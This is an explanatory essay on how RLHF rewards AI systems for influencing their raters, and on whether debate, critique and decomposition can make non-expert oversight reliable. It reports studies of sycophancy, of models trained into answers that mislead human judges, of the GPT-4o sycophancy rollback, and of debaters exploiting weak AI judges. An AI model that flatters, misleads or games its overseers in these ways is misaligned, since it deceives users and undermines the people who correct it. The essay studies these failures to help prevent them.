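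The claim that there is no fact to recover goes beyond the experiments. Infante and colleagues make the weaker claim that there is no general reason to expect consistent preferences behind inconsistent choices. That claim is easier to defend, and it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a reward model's scores as a record of people's values.

If a rater's attitudes leave a question open, no assumption about the rater's mistakes can uncover an answer, although a developer may still have to choose one. In the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, by contrast, a correct normative assumption could help a developer find the rater's goal.

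### Preferences that are only partly settled

A rater can have settled preferences between some answers but not others. For example, a rater might always prefer an answer saying that Biden won the 2020 election to one saying that Donald Trump won, but sometimes prefer the true answer to a refusal and sometimes the refusal. Infante and colleagues describe a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed for economists to handle such cases. It ranks two options only if the person prefers the same one in every context.

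Leaving two answers unranked is different from calling them equally good. Take the two answers about the cough again, with the same scores of 8 for safety and 4 for clarity for the cautious one, and 5 and 8 for the confident one. Let w be the share of the weight that goes to safety. Their overall scores are then

cautious: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

confident: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w.

The cautious answer ranks higher if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If the rater's values establish only that w is between one half and two thirds, neither answer ranks higher at every weight the rater could accept. An answer with 4 for safety and 3 for clarity would rank below both throughout that range, so its place in the ranking is settled.

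Now suppose an editor raises the cautious answer's clarity from 4 to 4.5. The new version is better than the old one at every weight in the range. But it still loses to the confident answer at a weight of one half, by 6.25 to 6.5, and still wins at two thirds. If the original answers had been exactly equal, this small improvement would have put the cautious one ahead.

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't represent this pattern. If the confident answer had the same score as both versions of the cautious one, those two versions would be tied, although one is plainly better. Any other scores would rank the confident answer above or below at least one version, but the rater's values don't rank it against either. A developer could instead keep a range of weights and rank two answers only when every weight in the range puts them in the same order.

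Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, testing more contexts can never rank a pair that lacks a ranking, and may remove the rankings of other pairs. To keep the ranking useful, they suggest discarding choices that people made when something impaired their attention or their ability to process information. A company could similarly discard ratings from people who were exhausted or had misread the question, but it would need a normative assumption to decide which other conditions count as impairments. The pair would also remain unranked if an unimpaired rater weighed safety differently on two screens.

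## When the system being trained influences its judges

The argument's fifth premise is that training on ratings rewards a model for influencing its judges as well as for doing better work, and that each round of training can add to the effect. This can happen without the model planning to influence anyone. If raters score impressive answers higher, training makes those answers more frequent, just as it does with accurate ones.

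### How an answer can win approval without being better

Suppose a company trains a chatbot for many rounds on ratings of its answers to the user who has been coughing for a month. The answers could win more approval by becoming more useful or by exploiting a fixed bias in the raters. If raters mistake confidence for expertise, training will favour confident answers, even if the raters have all the relevant facts and what they want has not changed.

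Hiding a relevant fact can also win approval. A rater who would have preferred the cautious answer may approve one that never mentions a doctor, because nothing in it makes the rater consider whether the user should see one. Finally, the answers could change what raters prefer. After reading hundreds of soothing answers, a rater might come to think that a medical chatbot is meant to soothe people.

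A developer can try to correct for a known bias, and can counter an omission by giving raters the missing fact. A changed preference is harder to deal with, because the rater would approve of the answer even with full information and no bias. The developer then has to decide whether the old or the new preference counts.

Raters are easier to influence when they form their preferences on the spot. In the earlier example, a rater who firmly gives safety 60% of the weight will prefer the cautious answer. But if a rater's values leave that weight anywhere between half and two thirds, an answer that makes clarity seem important could lead the rater to weight safety and clarity equally and so prefer the confident answer. The answer could do this without containing anything false or contradicting anything the rater believes.

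### Scores that rise faster than quality

A reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, who are imperfect judges of quality. Over-optimization happens when training pushes the score so high that it stops being a good guide to quality. Suppose each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will be about 3.3 points above average, with about 1.7 of those points coming from quality and the rest from favourable error.

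Quality still rises in this example, but it can fall when the features that raise the score replace useful ones. For instance, light training might add a little reassurance and leave a warning in, while heavy training might replace the warning with reassurance.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a well-documented way of winning approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

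*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers, and traces this to a particular bias in raters' comparisons. In its tests, whether the reward leaned towards or away from sycophancy predicted whether a model became more or less sycophantic. Training on ratings therefore needn't make a model more sycophantic if the ratings don't favour agreement.

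Raters favour answers that agree with the user more in some datasets than in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure this agreement in three datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

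Agreement is often appropriate, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who judges and what the company asks them to do. They also found that, across 14 models and with no further training, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

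A small preference for agreement can matter once training amplifies it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

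OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. Its explanation is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to the sycophancy. Asking more users whether they liked the model would probably not have revealed the problem, since the update had made the model more pleasing.

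### Wrong answers that look right

Even a non-expert rater who doesn't want flattery may approve a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for the quick checks people tend to make.

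They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computing students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
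| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The judges put in at least as much effort after the models were trained, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself misled people far less often.

Flaws in the training weaken this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task never received the passages. The model in training received only the beginning of each one, and about 86 to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could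 still learn to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the Chatbot Arena reward, with a newer model, full passages and other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original pattern. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, which had also seen many incomplete problems.

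The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, but they are more informative about training in which the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A company could create such a reward in good faith by asking non-experts to judge work they can't check. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment measured how strong it is.

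### When the system can change the standard

Showing judges the full passage would help them catch a wrong answer, but if the system has changed what they want, more information wouldn't determine whether their old or new preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem formally.

Let θ stand for a person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Let R(a, θ) be the reward that a person in state θ would give to a system's action a. Standard training assumes a single, fixed R. Here the system's actions can change θ, so someone has to say which state of mind should judge each action. Suppose the person starts in state θ₀, moves to θ₁ after the system's action a₁, and moves to θ₂ after a₂. Three possible standards are

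initial preferences: R(a₁, θ₀) + R(a₂, θ₀)

current preferences: R(a₁, θ₀) + R(a₂, θ₁)

final preferences: R(a₁, θ₂) + R(a₂, θ₂).

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first gives a reward of 10 for being left alone and −100 for seeing the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 for more of them and −100 for being left alone. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Over two steps, the totals are:

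| What the system does | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Bob alone twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shows theories, then leaves him alone | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Leaves him alone, then shows theories | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Shows theories twice | −200 | 0 | 200 |

The system should convert Bob if it is judged by his final preferences, and leave him alone if it is judged by his initial or current ones. Adding a third step reverses the result for current preferences, because converting him then gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Given enough time, the later gains from changing Bob outweigh the initial loss.

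Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any effect it has on them has already happened. With a single step, the final standard gives 100 for showing Bob the theories and 10 for leaving him alone, so a system can gain by influencing someone even without a long relationship with them.

The initial standard has its own problems. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would favour keeping him one, even if he later had doubts. It can also favour changing someone. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it, and a system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

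Judging instead by what Bob would want after careful reflection requires someone to decide which state of mind deserves that authority. Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same rewards to Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once exercise has energized her, she wants the nudges. Many people would side with the original Bob and the energized Diana. A rule based only on the rewards would have to treat the two cases alike, so telling them apart requires a normative assumption about which changes are good.

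Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious standard allows the system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob from the theories, but it also prevents the system from getting Diana off the sofa.

### How far conversations move people

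How much this matters depends on how far AI systems can change what people think and want. Experiments have mostly tested users, not paid raters, and researchers have often instructed the system to persuade. These experiments therefore give some idea of how much a system can influence people, but not of how often training on approval leads it to do so.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

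The chatbot had few chances to bring up the subject, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances didn't change their views more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. Heavier persuasion might have lowered its approval further. When Velez and colleagues replayed users' opening messages, a reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations above openly persuasive ones. Training on approval may therefore discourage blatant persuasion more than subtle influence.

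The covert effect didn't vary with how far people started from the middle of the scale. The openly persuasive conversation moved people with extreme positions less, but only in some analyses. These results are weak evidence on whether settled views are harder to move, because people with extreme views don't always hold them more firmly than people with moderate views do.

Large effects can also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI system's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points right after a conversation to 1.9 when people answered again five to ten months later.

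A small experiment on moral judgments found changes that lasted at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the wrongness of various acts from 1 to 9, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings after neutral conversations hardly changed. The chatbot argued for leniency about acts people had rated above the midpoint and for strictness about those they had rated below it. High and low ratings tend to move toward the middle on a second measurement anyway, which could explain the change. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but a larger study that chose the direction at random would be more convincing.

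Conversations can also affect whether people want to talk to an AI system. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with either an AI system or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. Judging from the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI beforehand, so most of the gap came from people who shifted toward humans after talking to one. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

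### Limiting optimization and refreshing the ratings

Developers can reduce these effects by training less or by penalizing the system more strongly for drifting from the starting model. A stronger penalty leaves less opportunity to exploit a bias, but it also limits genuine improvement. Developers can also reward each answer separately, so that the system gains nothing from changing how the same person rates later answers.

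Shortening the system's horizon can't remove influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click now but damages trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. Under the current standard, however, converting Bob is worthwhile only over a longer period, so no single horizon prevents both clickbait and his conversion.

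New ratings help when the reward model is wrong about what raters prefer. If it has learned to reward a phrase that raters find irritating, their next round of comparisons should correct it. But if the raters share a bias or don't know a relevant fact, their new ratings will repeat the error. Carroll and colleagues add that a person whose preference has already changed may express the new preference in later ratings. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more theories however often a developer collected new ratings.

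A company could look for changes in its raters' views by having some raters judge only the latest model while others rate it in every round. If both groups began with similar views but the experienced raters came to like soothing answers much more, something in the process probably changed them. The cause might be the repeated questions rather than the model's answers, so the company would also need a third group that answered the same number of questions about a model that didn't change.

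### Separating learning from manipulation

Even a clear change in preferences would not prove that anything had gone wrong, because ordinary advice changes them too. A doctor may persuade a patient to care more about sleep, and a friend may talk someone into valuing honesty over comfort. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count, and that changing people for the better can be the whole purpose of tutoring or therapy.

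Some changes in people's choices look like learning. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI system found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. It is reasonable to choose differently after learning this, but it would be less reasonable if the system had seemed supportive only because it agreed with everything.

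In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing AI influence with a process that many people already consider fair, the deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups, and answers the same questions before and afterwards. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed policies that earlier polls had covered, and the rest discussed travel.

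The policy conversations tended to shift average opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the polls had, while the conversations about travel did not. This is encouraging, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that people could reach the same conclusions in different ways. They also advise against training systems to match the polls. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations did not.

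How people's views changed can be better evidence than the direction of the change. A company could tell people what a chatbot had left out and how it had tried to influence them, then see whether they kept their new view. It could also test the chatbot with the same question from users with opposite opinions, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends for measuring sycophancy. If the chatbot tells both that they are right about a matter of fact, it is probably telling them what they want to hear. How long a change lasts is less informative, because people can forget something true and go on believing something false.

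These tests work best when people had a view beforehand or when facts can settle the question. A rater who had never weighed tact against bluntness has no earlier preference to return to, and may approve of whatever the chatbot encouraged, just as Bob would approve after his conversion. Asking people in advance what kinds of influence they would accept avoids some of this circularity. Someone who can't yet say whether tact matters more than bluntness may still know that they want to hear the best case for each.

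## Whether AI assistance can make a non-expert's judgment reliable

If a chatbot wins a rater's approval by leaving out a fact, a second AI system could point that fact out. Most scalable oversight methods build on this idea of using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. How much these methods can achieve depends on what the person is missing.

### Three things a judge may lack

A rater comparing the two answers about a month-long cough may not know that a cough lasting that long should be checked by a doctor. Another may have the medical guidance open but lack the time or skill to find the right paragraph and apply it. A third may know all the relevant facts but not have decided how much a chatbot should worry most users in order to catch a few serious illnesses.

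An AI assistant can supply facts the rater lacks and do much of the reading and reasoning. It can't look up a preference that the rater has never formed. It might help the rater form one, but it would then be influencing the person who judges its work.

A missing fact can look like an unsettled preference, because either can make people change their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied how raters' choices are affected by their beliefs about the AI system's capabilities. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short route along a cliff edge or a longer one away from it. Say that arriving by the short route earns 10 points, going over the cliff loses 90, and the long route always earns 4. If f is the chance of a fall, the short route earns 10 − 100f on average, so it is better only when f is below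 6%. Two raters with identical values will disagree if one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 10%.

To test whether such beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers kept only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not apply to hesitant judgments.

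The crash video may have made safety seem more important to people, as well as changing their beliefs about the car, just as a screen that mentions fact-checking can make accuracy seem more important. People wrote more negative comments about the car's skills after the crash video, which supports a change in belief but doesn't rule out a change in priorities. A follow-up study could test this by telling both groups how often the car really crashes. If different beliefs caused the different choices, most of the gap between the groups' choices should then disappear.

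Dandekar and colleagues recommend giving raters this kind of information by showing them representative videos of the system's current behaviour before they judge. They warn that a company could also use such videos to manipulate raters by hiding the system's failures. In their simulations, training usually worked best when the simulated rater knew how often an AI agent moved at random. An agent that never did so earned 7.9 points on average when the rater knew this, and 3.5 when the rater thought half its moves were random. But when 10% of the agent's moves were random, a rater who wrongly assumed perfect control produced a better agent than one who knew the truth.

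### How the main methods work

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. A developer gives two equally capable AI systems, often copies of the same model, different answers to the same question. Over several rounds, each system defends its answer and attacks the other's claims. A judge who knows less than either system reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Lying should then be a losing strategy, because the opponent is able to expose the lie and has an incentive to do so. The judge also has less to check, because if the debaters agree on 99 steps of a 100-step argument, the judge can concentrate on the one they dispute.

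Theorists have designed rules for debate that provably lead to correct verdicts under stated assumptions. But many tasks have subjective or loosely defined goals, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that checking an AI system's work on them still requires human judgment. Errors in that judgment can undermine debate. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues showed theoretically that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win.

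Another method, decomposition, breaks a task into parts that are easier to check. Suppose an AI system has written a report concluding that a drug is safe for children. An assistant could list the trials the report relies on and ask, for each one, who took part, what dose they received and whether the report copied the results correctly. A non-expert can answer these questions by reading documents. The answers combine into a verdict on each trial, and those verdicts into one on the report.

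With AI critique, one system writes an answer, another looks for mistakes in it, and the judge reads both. A critic can conclude that the answer is right, whereas a debater usually has to defend an assigned side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

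Researchers can test any of these methods by "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name comes from using an AI system whose ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert supervises the system using the oversight method, and the researchers compare the result with that of expert supervision. If non-experts are right 55% of the time alone and 75% with the method, while experts are right 95% of the time, the method has closed half the gap between non-experts and experts.

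*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the non-expert in this test as someone who "has intentions but is a weak supervisor". The test therefore assumes a person who already wants something definite and lacks only the means to get it, such as someone who knows what an app should do but can't read its code. That assumption doesn't fit a rater who has never decided how to weigh tact against bluntness.

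### What happened when people had help

In an early sandwiching experiment (Samuel Bowman and colleagues, 2022), people who discussed difficult questions with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025). On questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This suggests that some people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. People may also have talked for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. Dividing the questions in this way can produce more right answers than either the person or the chatbot would alone, but nobody checks the chatbot's answers, and the advantage disappears once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

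For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few participants would know, including contract law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told 192 people that a chatbot was right most of the time, and each person discussed four questions with it. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

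Half of these people first read arguments that the chatbot had written for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They improved no more than the others overall, but were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This is encouraging because the purpose of oversight is to catch such errors, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer even though the chatbot had been wrong when the researchers tested it. In 40 of these, the person caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time.

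The second study gave participants more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. A separate group of ten people with no AI help also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

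The online research left people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people may have treated any detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer. The lists of suggested questions may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help. The results suggest that people who have access to the facts and time to read them may still be unable to use them well.

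Carro and colleagues obtained better results with debate. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, giving three short speeches each. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead had a single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

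Much of this contrast comes from the groups' different starting points. The debate group began ten points behind and finished nine points ahead. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could easily produce a nine-point difference. The final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy improved more when the researchers pooled the judgments of small groups and gave confident people more weight, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

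Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

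The experiment left out one of debate's main defences, because the researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged and the opponent could not point out the fallacies or the empty jargon. They also selected rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, which probably made the effect larger. However, a system in training would have many more chances to discover which styles win.

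### AI judges and wider gaps in ability

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker AI model in their place. Models make it easier to study how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows, which Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did using the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability

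1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for general ability and others for its skill in particular oversight games. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. In debates on questions that test truthfulness, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge.

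They then calculated how well a weak trusted model could oversee a much stronger one. The weak model could first oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a still stronger one, and every step had to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the three other games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. For comparison, a judge guessing at random would pick the right side of a single debate half the time.

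The finding that better judges cope well with better debaters may not apply to harder problems. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions were equally difficult throughout. A more capable judge may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether AI judges could provide better rewards for training. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a program could check. In one version, the stronger model wrote an answer and defended it. In the other, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the answer and why. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all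 the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge often stopped checking for itself. Without a critic, these judges had worked through the problem themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts. With a critic, they did so in 16% to 31%, because they tended to summarize the arguments instead. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will check the critic's claims, before relying on it.

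Results also vary between AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on their judges' verdicts, but other researchers have trained models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticized it, the first replied and an AI judge gave a verdict. Compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, this reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debate may therefore make it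 harder for models to earn reward by influencing the judge, without removing their incentive to try.

### Tests that come with an answer key

All these experiments needed a way to mark the judges' verdicts:

| Study | Judges | Questions | What determined the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | People | Law, medicine and Lojban | Experts in each subject |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models | Science and technology | Statements the researchers had prepared as true or false |
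| Liu and colleagues | People | Detective stories | The published solution |
| Engels and colleagues | AI models | Truthfulness and other subjects | Labels in the datasets |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Programming and visual puzzles | Automatic tests and stored solutions |

With an answer key, researchers can measure whether AI assistance supplied a missing fact or made up for a lack of time or skill, but not whether it gave someone a well-founded preference. That would require a key containing the preference the person ought to end up with. For example, a judge who identified the culprit in every detective story might still have no settled view on whether a chatbot should be blunt.

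Researchers can also check judges' accuracy on some controversial questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and judges who cared about the subject and held strongly opposing beliefs about it. Judges who read debates were right 70.1% of the time.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure even on factual questions. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery point out that a judge who believes everything an AI system tells it will be accurate as long as the system is honest, though such a judge provides no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth:

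advantage of honesty = log(p_true) − log(p_false).

Here p_true is how strongly the judge believes the system when it argues for the true answer, and p_false is how strongly the judge believes it when it argues for the false one. If these are 80% and 60%, the advantage is 0.29. If the judge believes the system equally in both cases, the advantage is zero, however accurate the judge's verdicts are.

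In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and an AI judge, debate gave honesty a larger advantage than the alternatives did. The researchers acknowledge that methods which do well in such tests may work only where someone knows the answer. The formula itself requires a known answer, so to use it on whether a chatbot should be tactful or blunt, a researcher would first have to declare one of them the true answer.

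### Judgment that remains after dividing a task

Decomposition may not turn a question of values entirely into small factual ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some of the parts will still require judgment. Their paper is about using AI systems to research whether more advanced AI systems are safe. One part of that research might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new, more capable one. Existing methods assume that a single person can judge each part correctly, but experts are likely to disagree about this one.

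Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they think it is an open question how often this is true of safety research.

Putting the parts back together can also be difficult. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A person who checks each study competently but overlooks the shared assumption could be far too confident in the conclusion.

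Experts who disagree about an experiment's relevance may be disagreeing about a fact, such as whether the new system will behave safely. Later events could show who was right, though perhaps too late to prevent harm. The experts may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable in return for the system's benefits, and later events may not settle that. The report on the children's drug contains both kinds of question. Whether a trial on teenagers is a good guide to effects on toddlers is a difficult question of fact. How many cases of nausea are worth one fewer hospital stay is a question of value, and dividing the report into smaller parts doesn't remove it.

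Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new oversight methods on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, or on completed research projects whose results the AI system hasn't seen. Both would be good tests of whether help makes up for missing knowledge or skill, but they depend on answers that experts or later research have already provided.

### One question, debated twice

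The cough example can show how the same debate works on a fact and on a value. In an invented factual dispute, the debater for the confident answer claims that medical guidance advises seeing a doctor only after eight weeks of coughing. The opponent quotes a line recommending a visit after three weeks. The first debater replies that this line applies only to smokers, and the opponent quotes the sentence before it, which refers to all adults. The judge can now settle the dispute without knowing any medicine, by checking whether that sentence is in the guidance.

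The evidence gives a judge who first favoured the confident answer a good reason to switch. It should also persuade people who began with different views or saw the question on a different screen, provided they check it.

Now suppose that both debaters accept every fact, including that two in a hundred users with such a cough have a serious illness. The first argues that the cautious answer would needlessly worry the other 98. The second replies that worry passes, while a missed illness can be fatal. The first says that weeks of anxiety are a real harm and that people who want certainty can ask a follow-up question. Both make reasonable points that no quotation can refute. The debate has again narrowed the dispute, this time to how much safety should count against peace of mind.

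If the two answers keep their earlier scores, with peace of mind in place of clarity, the cautious one wins only when safety gets more than about 57% of the weight. A judge whose values allow any weight between one half and two thirds could reasonably choose either answer, and the choice might depend on which debater spoke last. It would still enter the training data as a win for one side, just as it would after the factual debate.

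### The case that debate can help with values

Defenders of scalable oversight can reply that many of the questions people need to ask about AI systems are factual, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw, whether a system did what it reported doing, or whether a cited study supports a claim. A supervisor who could reliably answer such questions would catch much dangerous behaviour without having to settle any conflict of values.

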